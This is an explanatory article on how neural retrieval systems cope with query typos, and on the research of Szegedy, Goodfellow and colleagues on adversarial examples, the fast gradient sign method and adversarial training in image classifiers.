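# Typos, adversarial examples and the robustness of neural retrieval

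## What are neural retrieval, typos and adversarial examples?

Neural retrieval uses neural networks to find the passages in a large collection of texts that answer a query. Older search programs look for the words in the query. A neural system turns the query and every passage into vectors (lists of numbers, also known as embeddings) and returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. A search for "heart attack" can therefore return a passage that mentions only "myocardial infarction".

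Small changes in the input can disrupt a neural retrieval system. A benign typo is an accidental spelling mistake. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly to make the model get it wrong, after searching for the most harmful change. The two may look identical, since either can be a swapped letter, but they come about differently, and this determines what a defence has to achieve.

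MS MARCO, a public collection of search queries and passages that researchers use to train and test retrieval systems, includes a real user's misspelled query, "sydeny climate". In *Dealing with Typos for BERT-based Passage Retrieval and Ranking*, Zhuang and Zuccon (2021) ran this query through a neural retriever with standard training, and the relevant passage did not appear in the first 1,000 results. When they trained the same kind of model on queries, about half of which they had deliberately misspelled, the passage appeared at rank 127, which is still further down than almost anyone reads. This is only one query, but when they misspelled thousands of test queries by program, the standard retriever's score on the main quality measure fell by about half.

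### From query to ranked list

Search systems usually work in two stages, because the most thorough way of comparing a query with a passage is too slow to apply to millions of passages. A fast method picks hundreds or thousands of candidates, and a slower one ranks them.

The traditional fast method is BM25, a keyword-matching formula. For each query word t, it looks up how often the word occurs in passage p and adds up the results:

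score(q, p) = Σ IDF(t) · f(t, p) · (k + 1) / (f(t, p) + k · (1 − b + b · |p| / L))

Here f(t, p) is the number of times the word t occurs in the passage p, |p| is the passage's length, L is the average passage length, and k and b are constants that engineers tune. IDF(t) is large for rare words and small for common ones. A word that is missing from the passage adds nothing to the score, so with "sydeny" in the query, a correctly spelled passage about Sydney is scored only on "climate".

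BM25 has a second weakness, which is that people often use different words from those in the passage they need. Dense retrievers are meant to solve this. The one that Zhuang and Zuccon tested rests on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. It works in these steps:

1. Before anyone searches, the model encodes every passage as a vector, and the system stores the vectors in an index.
2. When a query arrives, the model encodes it, once, as a vector of the same length.
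3. The system compares the query's vector with the passages' vectors, commonly by the inner product: multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results.
4. The passages with the highest sums become the candidates.

Zhuang and Zuccon found evidence that this design does not tolerate typos well in passage ranking, which they noted nobody had tested before. Many researchers had expected it to, because BERT's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the word pieces the model reads, breaks an unfamiliar word into smaller fragments that the model can still process.

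A re-ranker then reorders the candidates. It takes the query and one passage as a single input and scores their relevance. With 1,000 candidates, the model must process 1,000 pairs per query, so engineers keep it for the final stage. It also cannot recover a passage that the retriever did not return. Earlier work had typically re-ranked BM25's candidates, but Zhuang and Zuccon re-ranked the dense retriever's because they expected BM25 to miss the relevant passages for misspelled queries.

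In their survey *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe both dense retrievers and re-rankers with one formula: f(q, d) = g(ψ(q), φ(d), η(q, d)). The functions ψ and φ extract features from the query and the document separately, η extracts features from the pair, and g combines these features into a score. A dense retriever usually has no η, so it turns the query into a single vector before comparing it with any passage. If a typo distorts that vector, it distorts every comparison. A re-ranker can at least compare the fragments of "sydeny" with the word "Sydney".

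A toy example with two-dimensional vectors shows how a distorted query vector changes the ranking (BERT's standard version uses 768 dimensions). Suppose passage A, on the climate of Sydney, has the vector (1, 0), and passage B, on climate in general, has the vector (0, 1). If the correctly spelled query has the vector (0.8, 0.6), A scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8 and B scores 0.6, so A ranks first. If a typo moves the query vector to (0.6, 0.8), A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.8, so B ranks first.

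The ranking depends on how far the query moves along the line between the two passages. A's lead over B is the inner product of the query with A − B, here (1, −1). The typo moved the query by (−0.2, 0.2), which changed A's lead from 0.2 to −0.2. A move of the same length in another direction, (0.2, 0.2), would have left the lead unchanged. An attacker, unlike someone who makes a typo by accident, looks for the direction that does the most damage. In 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy studied how much damage a small move in the worst direction can do, mainly for image classifiers.

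### Scoring a ranking

Three measures recur in this research.

MRR@10 (mean reciprocal rank at 10) is the average, over all queries, of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage. A query scores 0 if that passage ranks below 10th. For example, if the first relevant passages for three queries rank 1st, 4th and 25th, MRR@10 is (1 + 0.25 + 0) / 3, or about 0.42.

Recall@1000 is the share of a query's relevant passages that appear in the first 1,000 results. If a query has four relevant passages and three of them are in those results, recall is 0.75.

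nDCG@10 (normalized discounted cumulative gain) adds up the relevance grades of the top ten results, each divided by the base-2 logarithm of its rank plus one, and then divides the sum by what the best possible order would have earned. A query with one relevant passage, at rank 3, scores 1 / log₂(4) = 0.5. The measure suits collections in which judges graded passages on a scale instead of marking them simply relevant or not.

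Whether a repair seems to work can depend on the measure. For "sydeny climate", the retraining raised recall@1000 from 0 to 1, assuming one relevant passage, but MRR@10 stayed at 0 because ranks 127 and 5,000 are both outside the top 10. Recall is the better guide to whether a re-ranker will have a chance to move the passage up, while MRR@10 is closer to what a user sees. MRR@10 is also much more sensitive to changes near the top of the ranking. A drop from rank 1 to rank 2 lowers the query's score by 0.5, while a drop from rank 9 to rank 10 lowers it by about 0.01.

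Most of the experiments use MS MARCO. Its passage-ranking set has 8.8 million passages, about 503,000 training queries and 6,980 development queries. The queries average about six words, and researchers usually report results on the development queries. Some studies use smaller test sets. For example, *Revisiting Query Variation Robustness of Transformer Models* (Hagen, Scells and Potthast, 2024) uses 43 queries from the 2019 TREC Deep Learning evaluation campaign and 200 from ANTIQUE, a question collection.

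MS MARCO contains very few typos. Zhuang and Zuccon looked through the queries by hand and suspected that the curators had removed most misspellings. A high score on the original queries is therefore almost no evidence of how well a model handles misspelled ones, and researchers generally have to generate typos with a program.

### How common typos are

Hagen and colleagues put the figure at "up to 26%" of queries, citing a 2003 study. That study, *Mining longitudinal web queries* (Wang, Berry and Yang, 2003), analysed 541,920 queries that users sent to a single academic website between 1997 and 2001. *Spelling Correction in the PubMed Search Engine* (Wilbur, Kim and Xie, 2006) reports the study's 26% as a misspelling rate for words, not queries. The two rates can differ widely. If each word independently had a 5% chance of a slip, a three-word query would contain at least one slip about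 14% of the time. Either way, 26% is a poor estimate for search in general today, because the queries are old and come from one website.

Other estimates are lower. In a blog post from around 2021, Google said that one in ten searches is misspelled. *Enhancing Relevance of Embedding-based Retrieval at Walmart* (2024) gives roughly 13% for product searches. The *Webis Query Spelling Corpus 2017* (2017), a set of 54,772 web queries that people checked by hand, lists alternative spellings for 9,171 of them, or 16.7%. In *QSpell 250K* (2025), Ye, Jia and colleagues give the error rate for a smaller set of 5,892 queries from a Microsoft competition as 16% in the text and 19% in a table. About half the queries in their own Chinese and English collection contain errors, but that figure doesn't measure how common errors are in searches, because they filtered the search logs for queries likely to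 be wrong.

The newest large count comes from Sri Lanka's national medicines register. In *Nationwide analysis of medicine search behaviour and system performance*, Athauda-Arachchi, Athauda-Arachchi and Fernandopulle (2026) examined 1,497,304 searches from July 2024 to July 2025. About 85% matched a registered name exactly, and the other 15% or so needed fuzzy matching, which accepts a name that differs by a few characters. That 15% includes partial names as well as misspellings, so the true typo rate may be lower, and drug names are harder to spell than most words. Across these counts, the error rate seems to be somewhere between one query in ten and one in six, though each count uses a different definition of an error.

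Most typos are small. In the Sri Lankan data, about 10% of all searches were one character away from a registered name, 3% were two away and 2% were further off. Wilbur and colleagues collected about a million corrections from the logs of PubMed, the medical literature search engine, and found that 87% of the misspelled words were a single edit away from the correct spelling. They acknowledge that their method of pairing errors with corrections somewhat favoured single edits. Even so, experiments that change one letter per query test a common kind of error.

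Not every typo reaches the retriever. Google corrects spelling before it looks for results, and Walmart also runs a spell checker, though its engineers report that some misspellings get through. Spell checkers have to handle many rare misspellings. Google counts more than 10,000 variations of queries like "YouTube", and many misspelled queries appear only once. A company or hospital that installs an off-the-shelf dense retriever without a spell checker passes all its users' typos to the model.

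### Noise, new queries and opponents

"Robust" can mean at least three things in this field. A robust system may give good average results when users make accidental mistakes. It may give good results on out-of-distribution queries, which are of a kind that was rare or absent in the training data. Or it may hold up against an opponent who searches for the inputs on which it performs worst.

Liu and colleagues divide the subject a little differently. They treat consistent performance across ordinary queries as one kind of robustness, alongside out-of-distribution and adversarial robustness, and they count user queries of varying quality as out-of-distribution. There is still a case for treating typos separately, because researchers can easily simulate random slips but not every kind of query that users might write.

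By the basic definition, a model is δ-robust if its average scores on the original test set and a new test set differ by no more than δ. A retriever that scores 0.30 on clean queries and 0.27 on misspelled ones is robust at δ = 0.05 but not at δ = 0.02. A useless retriever that scores 0 on both sets is perfectly robust by this definition, so δ is only meaningful alongside the scores themselves. The result also depends on which new test set the tester chose.

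A system can handle typos well without being any better at other unfamiliar queries. Hagen and colleagues compared several embedding models on altered versions of the same queries. When they swapped neighbouring letters in the TREC queries, the nDCG@10 of an ordinary BERT-based model fell from 0.70 to 0.52, while that of a character-based model trained on misspelled queries fell only from 0.64 to 0.59. When they shuffled the word order instead, the ordinary model lost 0.03 and the typo-trained one lost 0.06. With 43 queries, neither loss was statistically significant, so this is only a hint, but it fits their broader finding that training for one type of variation may make results worse on others. This matters in practice because, according to a figure they cite, about 70% of information-seeking web queries are strings of keywords rather than full questions.

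A high average success rate is an even weaker guarantee against an opponent who chooses the typos. The correctly spelled query "sydney climate" has thirteen letters, so there are 13 × 25 = 325 ways to replace one letter with another. Suppose a retriever ranks the right passage first for 322 of them and loses it for the other three. A tester who draws substitutions at random will measure a success rate of about 99%, but an opponent who can try all 325 will find the three that fail and can use one of them every time.

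The reverse inference is better, but only for those 325 substitutions. A system that handles the worst of them also handles a random one, because average performance cannot be lower than worst-case performance. The guarantee does not cover a missing letter, let alone a question on a subject absent from the training data, which is not a small change to a familiar query.

In search, the attacker is seldom the person typing the query. Liu and colleagues point to content providers who want their own products or documents to rank highly, and who used to stuff pages with keywords. Against a neural system, they can look for wording that moves a passage's vector closer to those of the queries they care about, or plant new passages in the collection, which is known as corpus poisoning. Training a retriever only to ignore misspellings in queries does not expose it to either attack.

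## What did Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy show about small perturbations?

Researchers first learned how worst-case input changes work by studying image classifiers, which take pixel values and return a probability for each class on a fixed list. Images suit this work because a pixel's value can change by any small amount, while a letter can only be replaced with a different one.

### The discovery

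*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) showed that a neural network can label one photograph correctly and mislabel a second that looks identical. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues tested several networks and found such errors in all of them. Their paper introduced the term "adversarial examples" for these misclassified images. In 2024 it was runner-up for the first test-of-time award at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, according to NYU's *Runner up for test-of-time award at ICLR '24*.

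They took an image x, with pixel values between 0 and 1, chose a wrong class l, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the classifier label x + r as l. This problem is usually too hard to solve exactly, so they solved an easier one, which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) sets out in roughly this form:

minimise c · ‖r‖² + loss(x + r, l), with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

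Here ‖r‖² is the sum of the squared pixel changes. The loss falls as the model becomes more confident in class l, and the constant c sets the balance between keeping the change small and making the model confident in that wrong class. For each c, the optimisation algorithm L-BFGS adjusts r in many small steps. An outer search then looks for the c that gives the smallest successful change.

Szegedy and colleagues report that the search worked for every image they tried. Their networks ranged from small classifiers of handwritten digits to AlexNet, a large classifier of photographs. They made AlexNet label randomly chosen photographs as "ostrich", and the average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, which is far too small to see.

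Random noise did much less harm than worst-case changes. The images came from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. When the noise had a standard deviation of 1, people could hardly read the digits, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. It got none right after worst-case changes of about 0.06 per pixel.

The same changes also fooled other networks. The researchers split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained one network on each. The second network misclassified 5.9% of test images altered to fool the first, compared with 2.4% of images with random noise of about the same size. When the researchers increased the size of the changes from 0.06 to 0.1, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, but it stayed below 3% with random noise of that size.

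The usual explanation at the time was that deep networks are so nonlinear that a tiny change to the input can lead to an unrelated answer. Some people also blamed overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training data. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might resemble the rational numbers on the number line, in that a random test would almost never hit one, but there would be one right next to every image.

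Their own results didn't fit these explanations very well. As they pointed out, overfitting to particular training images can hardly explain why the same examples fool a network that never saw those images. They had also fooled softmax regression, a classifier that computes one weighted sum of the pixels for each class and converts the sums into probabilities. This classifier has no sharp bends, yet an average change of only 0.062 was enough to fool the most lightly regularised version, about the same as for the deep networks.

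### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that neural networks are vulnerable to small perturbations because they are too linear, which is almost the opposite of the usual explanation.

The argument starts from a single weighted sum. A linear model multiplies each input feature xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results to get an activation, w·x. Suppose an attacker adds a change η to the input. The activation becomes

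w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

so the attacker moves it by w·η. Suppose also that the attacker may change each feature by at most ε. The sum w·η is largest when every term wᵢηᵢ is as large as possible, which means moving a feature up by ε where its weight is positive and down by ε where its weight is negative. In symbols, η = ε · sign(w). Every term then contributes ε · |wᵢ|, and if there are n features with an average weight size of m, the total shift is

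w·η = ε · m · n

No feature has moved by more than ε, but the shift grows with the number of features.

An MNIST image has n = 784 pixels. With m = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, the worst-case shift is 0.25 × 0.1 × 784 = 19.6. Suppose instead that a coin toss decides whether each pixel moves up or down by 0.25. If all the weights are equal in size, each pixel contributes +0.025 or −0.025, and most of the contributions cancel. The average shift is 0, with a standard deviation of 0.025 × √784 = 0.7. The worst-case shift is therefore 28 standard deviations from the average, and random testing will practically never find it.

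In a model that converts its activation z into a probability using 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), increasing z from −9.8 to 9.8 raises the probability of a class from about 0.00005 to 0.99995. Increasing z by 0.7 from −9.8 raises the probability to only about 0.0001.

The gap between worst-case and random changes widens as inputs get larger, because the worst-case shift grows in proportion to n and the random one in proportion to √n. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so the ratio is about 388 instead of 28. These growth rates assume that the weights don't shrink as n grows. If the weights shrink in proportion to 1/√n, the typical random shift stays the same size and the worst-case shift grows in proportion to √n, so the ratio between them still grows in proportion to √n.

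Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that the model's behaviour is a mistake. Digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits, which discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the range. A classifier has no good reason to react to changes that the camera or file format would have discarded.

More recent experiments support the prediction that larger inputs are easier to attack. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, scaled the same pictures to four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, and trained separate classifiers for each size. They measured the mean squared pixel change needed to fool a classifier on 90% of the images. For one seed classifier that used JPEG compression as a defence, the required change fell from 0.0000294 at the smallest size to 0.0000066 at the largest, which roughly halves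 the typical change per pixel. The simple formula with constant weights also predicts a drop, but a much bigger one, because the largest images have 39 times as many pixels as the smallest. The researchers leave open whether the trend comes mainly from the geometry of high-dimensional data or from the design of the networks.

A dense retriever ranks passages by an inner product, which is also a weighted sum, so small, well-aligned changes to the query vector's 768 numbers would add up as they do for pixels. But someone typing a query can change only its letters, and how that changes the vector depends on the tokenizer and the rest of the model.

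### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no single weight vector w, but an attacker can use its gradient instead. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a list with one number per pixel, showing how quickly the loss would rise if that pixel increased slightly. If the network is nearly linear around the image, the gradient does the same job as the weights, and the worst change is

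η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

where J is the loss used in training, θ stands for the network's parameters, x is the image and y is its correct class. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It works in five steps:

1. Run the image through the network and compute the loss for the correct class.
2. Use backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during ordinary training, to get the gradient for each pixel.
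3. Keep only the sign of each gradient.
4. Move each pixel by ε in the direction of its sign.
5. Clip any pixel that has left the valid range back to the nearest allowed value, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes.

An imaginary image has three pixels with values (0.20, 0.90, 0.50), gradients (0.03, 1.20, −0.40) and ε = 0.25. The gradients' signs are plus, plus and minus, so the new values are 0.45, 1.15 and 0.25, and clipping reduces the second to 1.00. The first pixel moves by the full 0.25 despite its tiny gradient because the limit applies to each pixel separately, so moving it less would not let another pixel move more. To a linear approximation, the loss rises by 0.25 × 0.03 + 0.10 × 1.20 + 0.25 × 0.40, or about 0.23. Without clipping, it would have risen by about 0.41.

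The main advantage of FGSM is its speed. L-BFGS needs many passes through the network for every image, while FGSM needs only one gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues reported the following results for the models of the time:

| Model and test images | ε | Error on FGSM examples | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
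| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A maxout network is a deep network in which each unit computes several weighted sums and passes on the largest. This makes the network linear over large regions of its input. Confidence is the probability that a model gives to the class it chooses. The deep networks chose the wrong class most of the time, with confidence close to 1.

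A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the pixel range, and people can see it. Goodfellow and colleagues defended the choice by arguing that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or no ink, and that people can easily read the altered digits. The change is about four times the roughly 0.06 that the slower search needed, so FGSM finds adversarial examples quickly but doesn't find the smallest ones. It needed a much smaller change on larger images. With ε = 0.007, it changed how GoogLeNet, a large network of that period, classified a photograph, and the alteration was invisible to people.

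Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took the success of FGSM as evidence for the linear explanation, since its single straight step should fail if the loss curves sharply. Two findings weaken this evidence. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports more nonlinearity along the FGSM direction than along random ones. Multi-step attacks also beat FGSM, which Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) count as another problem for the theory in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*.

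### Training on worst-case inputs

A program that produces adversarial examples quickly can also supply them as training data. Szegedy and colleagues had already trained a small digit classifier this way, mixing a pool of adversarial examples into the training set and steadily replacing them with new ones. The test error fell below 1.2%. A similar network had an error of 1.6% with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and around 1.3% with dropout (which switches off random units during training). But each new adversarial example needed its own L-BFGS search, which made larger experiments impractical.

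Logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, shows what adversarial training changes. The classes are y = 1 and y = −1, and the model gives class 1 the probability σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) and b is a learned constant. The margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the model is right, and it grows as the model gives the correct class a higher probability. The ordinary loss is softplus(−y(w·x + b)), where softplus(z) = log(1 + eᶻ), so a larger margin means a smaller loss.

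The worst-case loss follows in four steps:

1. The gradient of the loss with respect to x is a positive number times −y · w.
2. Its sign is −y · sign(w), so FGSM adds η = −ε · y · sign(w) to the input.
3. This changes the activation by w·η = −ε · y · ‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.
4. The margin is y times the activation, so it changes by −ε · y² · ‖w‖₁. Since y² = 1 for both classes, it falls by ε‖w‖₁.

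The loss on the worst-case input is therefore

softplus(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))

The formula in Goodfellow and colleagues' paper multiplies the whole bracket by y, including the term ε‖w‖₁. This is correct for y = 1, but for y = −1 it would make the attack lower the loss. The term can matter a lot, as in their experiment, where a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on FGSM examples with ε = 0.25. FGSM is exact for this model, so no other change within the same limit on each pixel could have raised the loss further.

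Adversarial training resembles L1 weight decay, a standard technique that adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss to keep weights small. But adversarial training puts the penalty inside the softplus function, where its effect can shrink to almost nothing. Suppose ε‖w‖₁ = 2. For an image with a margin of 1, the loss rises from softplus(−1) = 0.31 to softplus(1) = 1.31. For an image with a margin of 12, it rises only to softplus(−10), which is about 0.00005, so the penalty has practically no effect. L1 weight decay would add the same amount to the loss for both images. In the paper's digit experiments, an L1 coefficient of just 0.0025 on the first layer left the network stuck at over 5% error on its training data, and smaller coefficients brought no benefit, whereas adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well.

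A linear model can gain only so much from this training, because it can't keep its output constant around each training image and also give different images different labels. A network with at least one hidden layer can, if the layer is large enough, though ordinary training gives it no reason to. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained deep networks on a mixture of two losses:

J̃(θ, x, y) = α · J(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · J(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

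The first term is the loss on the original image and the second is the loss on its FGSM version. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy set α to 0.5 and didn't try other values. In adversarial training, the program recomputes the adversarial examples as the parameters change, instead of making a fixed set of altered images in advance, so the network always trains against attacks on its current version.

Adversarial training reduced the error of a maxout network that already used dropout from 0.94% to 0.84% on unaltered MNIST images. The researchers then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and used its error on adversarial validation images to decide when to stop training, because the error on ordinary ones had leveled off. Four of five runs ended at 0.77% and one at 0.83%, an average of 0.782%. The larger network had an error of 1.14% without adversarial training, so size alone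 can't explain the gain. But the full drop from 0.94% amounts to about 16 of MNIST's 10,000 test images, and the researchers acknowledged that their result was statistically indistinguishable from an earlier 0.79% by another method.

The effect on adversarial examples was much larger, with the error on FGSM examples falling from 89.4% to 17.9%. The retrained network misclassified 19.6% of examples built against the original network, so its robustness didn't come merely from obscuring its own gradient. Its mean confidence when it made a mistake was still 81.4%. The 17.9% error applies only to a one-step attack with the same ε as in training. In their MIT lecture notes, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) advise against FGSM for both attack and defence because multi-step attacks are more effective.

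It remained unclear where to apply the changes. Szegedy and colleagues had improved test error only when they also altered the outputs of the inner layers, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues usually did better by altering the input alone. When they added small changes to inner layers whose values had no upper limit, the network learned to make those values very large, so the changes no longer mattered.

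### Noise, ensembles and other controls

To test whether any kind of altered training image would have helped, Goodfellow and colleagues trained one maxout network on images in which each pixel was randomly moved up or down by ε, and another on images in which each pixel changed by a random amount between −ε and ε. On FGSM examples, the first had an error rate of 86.2% and the second 90.4%, compared with 89.4% for a network with no such training. Both networks had a mean confidence of over 97% on the examples they misclassified.

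This is because, as the earlier arithmetic shows, random changes mostly cancel out, so training on them rarely exposes a network to the large shifts that an attacker can cause. In the example with 784 pixels, the shifts would be around 0.7 in training and 19.6 in an attack. Some random changes even make an image easier to classify.

Zhuang and Zuccon retrained their retriever on misspelled queries, which is closer to training on this random noise than to adversarial training, because a program chose the misspellings without looking for the most harmful ones. Such training suits accidental typos, which are also fairly random, better than it suits attacks. The comparison is only approximate, because one changed letter can't cancel out another the way hundreds of random pixel changes do.

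Averaging several models didn't help either. The researchers trained twelve maxout networks from different random starting points and averaged their predictions, which should have cancelled out errors caused by the quirks of individual networks. The averaged model's error rate was 91.1% on FGSM examples aimed at the whole group and 87.9% on examples aimed at just one member.

Another idea was that a model would resist attack if it learned what real digits look like, instead of only how to tell them apart. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tested one such generative model, which had an error rate of 0.88% on ordinary digits and 97.5% on FGSM examples. They allowed that some other form of generative training might work.

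The exception was the radial basis function (RBF) network, which measures how close an input is to a stored central point and gives a high probability only when the two are close. A shallow RBF network still misclassified 55.4% of the FGSM examples, but its mean confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary test images. Such low confidence is useful in a system that can refuse to answer. However, RBF units don't generalise well to shifted or otherwise transformed images, and deeper networks with enough RBF behaviour to resist attack had high error even on their training data. This fits the researchers' broader claim that the near-linear units that make networks easy to train also make them vulnerable to adversarial examples.

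### Why the same examples fool different models

An attacker often can't see inside the model they want to fool. If adversarial examples transfer from one model to another, the attacker can build them on a model of their own, so it matters in practice why the examples transfer.

On the linear view, an attacker only needs a direction that raises the loss and a large enough step. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by moving a picture of a 4 along the FGSM direction and recording the network's output for each class. The outputs changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers filled long unbroken stretches. A region of errors that large in one network could easily overlap with one in another, which would help explain why adversarial examples transfer. Transfer is very hard to explain on the rational-numbers view, because if each network had its own scattering of tiny failure points,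 two networks would have no reason to fail at the same ones.

However, the failures occur only in some directions. Mądry and colleagues cite a later count of only about 50 directions, all at right angles to one another, in which an attack on a network succeeded. That is still enough for different models to share some of them.

Overlapping regions would explain why two models are wrong about the same image, but not why they often choose the same wrong class. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy hypothesized that all these networks resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. A linear classifier learns similar weights from different samples of the same data, so networks that resemble it should make similar mistakes.

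They tested this with adversarial examples built against a deep maxout network. If the hypothesis is right, softmax regression, a linear model, should repeat the deep network's wrong answers more often than an RBF network does. On the examples that fooled the maxout network, softmax regression chose the same wrong class 54.6% of the time and the RBF network 16.0%. This comparison is somewhat skewed because the RBF network made fewer mistakes overall. When the researchers compared each model with the maxout network only on examples that both got wrong, softmax regression chose the same class 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%.

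The gap supports the hypothesis, but 54.3% is still surprisingly high, because two models picking at random among nine wrong classes would agree about 11% of the time. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's explanation is that the RBF network also behaves partly like a linear model, since it agreed with softmax regression 53.6% of the time. A simpler possible explanation is that some digits look alike. If an altered 4 looks more like a 9 than like anything else, many kinds of classifier, linear or not, will call it a 9. The authors claimed only that linear behaviour accounts for a significant part of transfer.

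### Confident answers to meaningless inputs

Adversarial examples start from a real image, but networks can also be fooled by images that don't show anything. In the same month, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced images that people could not recognise but leading networks classified with 99.99% confidence. One looked like television static, and the network labelled it a lion. They found these images either with evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly alter a population of images and keep the highest-scoring ones, or by following the gradient towards a chosen class.

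In an appendix, Goodfellow and colleagues showed that, for small images, it takes hardly any search to find meaningless inputs that a model classifies confidently. They generated 10,000 images of random noise, ran digit classifiers on them and counted an error whenever a model assigned any digit a probability above 50%. The maxout network made errors on 98.35% of the images, with a mean confidence of 92.8%. Softmax regression made errors on 59.8%, and the RBF network on none. A convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a confident answer for 93.4% of 1,000 noise images.

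The linear explanation also accounts for these results. A weighted sum keeps growing as the input moves away from the training data, so a linear model tends to be most confident about the inputs least like its training data, while an RBF network is least confident about them. The 98.35% is an extreme case because the noise in this test was very far from the training data. Its pixel values had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of them were below 0 or above 1 and could not occur in a normal MNIST image.

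When the maxout digit network misclassified noise, it answered 5 almost half the time and never answered 8. To make a network predict a particular class, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added one gradient step towards that class to the noise. On CIFAR-10 this worked 75.3% of the time on average, from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks, and an attacker can try again with new noise. Training on noise images reduced the digit classifier's error on random noise to zero, but a single gradient step from the noise could still fool it.

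Salvatore and colleagues repeated this kind of test on newer models and kept every pixel within the valid range. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network assigned a chosen class at least 90% confidence. For a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, these images still looked like noise, and they varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions. Real photographs of one class vary in only about 10 by the same measure. They found the same problem in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text by comparing their vectors, much as a dense retriever matches passages with queries. Real photographs typically have a similarity of about 0.3 to a short description such as "an image of a cat". Starting from noise, the researchers produced meaningless images with a similarity of at least 0.6 to "a photo of a bedroom".

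Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that models built from linear parts behave reasonably only in a very thin region around their training data. They compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village, which looks convincing from the usual viewpoints but has nothing behind it. On this view, a high test score shows that a model does well on inputs like those in the test set, but gives very little information about how it handles other inputs.

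## Why do adversarial examples persist, and can training remove them?

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy blamed adversarial examples on the near-linear behaviour of neural networks. Other researchers have since proposed different causes. The cause matters in practice because better training might fix overfitting but cannot easily remove a weakness that comes from the data itself.

### Objections to the linear explanation

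Tanay and Griffin (2016) point out in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that the worst-case shift w·η grows in proportion to the number of pixels, but so does the ordinary activation w·x if the typical weights and pixel values stay the same. Adding pixels therefore doesn't help the attack overcome that activation. To test this, they enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and fooling either one on 99% of the test images took a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel, although the larger images had 51 times as many pixels.

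This is a good objection to the claim that larger inputs are easier to attack, at least for linear models. The evidence on deep networks supports the claim, since Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues could fool their networks with smaller changes per pixel when the images were larger. The objection also doesn't affect the gap between worst-case and random changes, because that gap doesn't depend on the size of w·x.

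Tanay and Griffin also built two classes of image for which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Every image is 100 × 100 pixels with random noise in its left half, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To change its output, an attacker has to turn the black half white, which produces an image that belongs to the other class. This is consistent with Goodfellow and colleagues, who had said only that a linear model can have adversarial examples, but it shows that their argument can't be used to predict which problems will have them.

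On real digits, the changes that fool a linear classifier are easy to see and look roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7. The change that fooled GoogLeNet was invisible in the image and looked like noise when viewed on its own. Tanay and Griffin doubted that one explanation covered both cases.

Their own explanation is that the boundary between two classes can tilt until it lies very close to the data. Suppose the two classes sit at x = −1 and x = 1, and a second feature, z, has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.001. A classifier that checks whether x > 0 has its boundary at a distance of 1 from each class. A classifier that checks whether x + 50z > 0 gives the same answers on practically all the data, because z would have to reach 0.02, or 20 standard deviations, to outweigh x. But an attacker can change the second classifier's answer by moving z by just over 0.02. A test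 set won't reveal the difference, since it contains no images with such values of z.

In this account, a boundary tilts when the model overfits. Tanay and Griffin trained linear classifiers on images of 3s and 7s with seven strengths of regularisation, which penalises large weights. With the strongest regularisation, the boundary was almost the same as that of a classifier that picks the class with the nearer average image. With the weakest, the boundary tilted by about 83 degrees, the error on new images rose, and the changes needed to fool the classifier became faint and noise-like, as they were for GoogLeNet. They suggested that adversarial examples for deep networks might have the same origin and that suitable regularisation might remove them.

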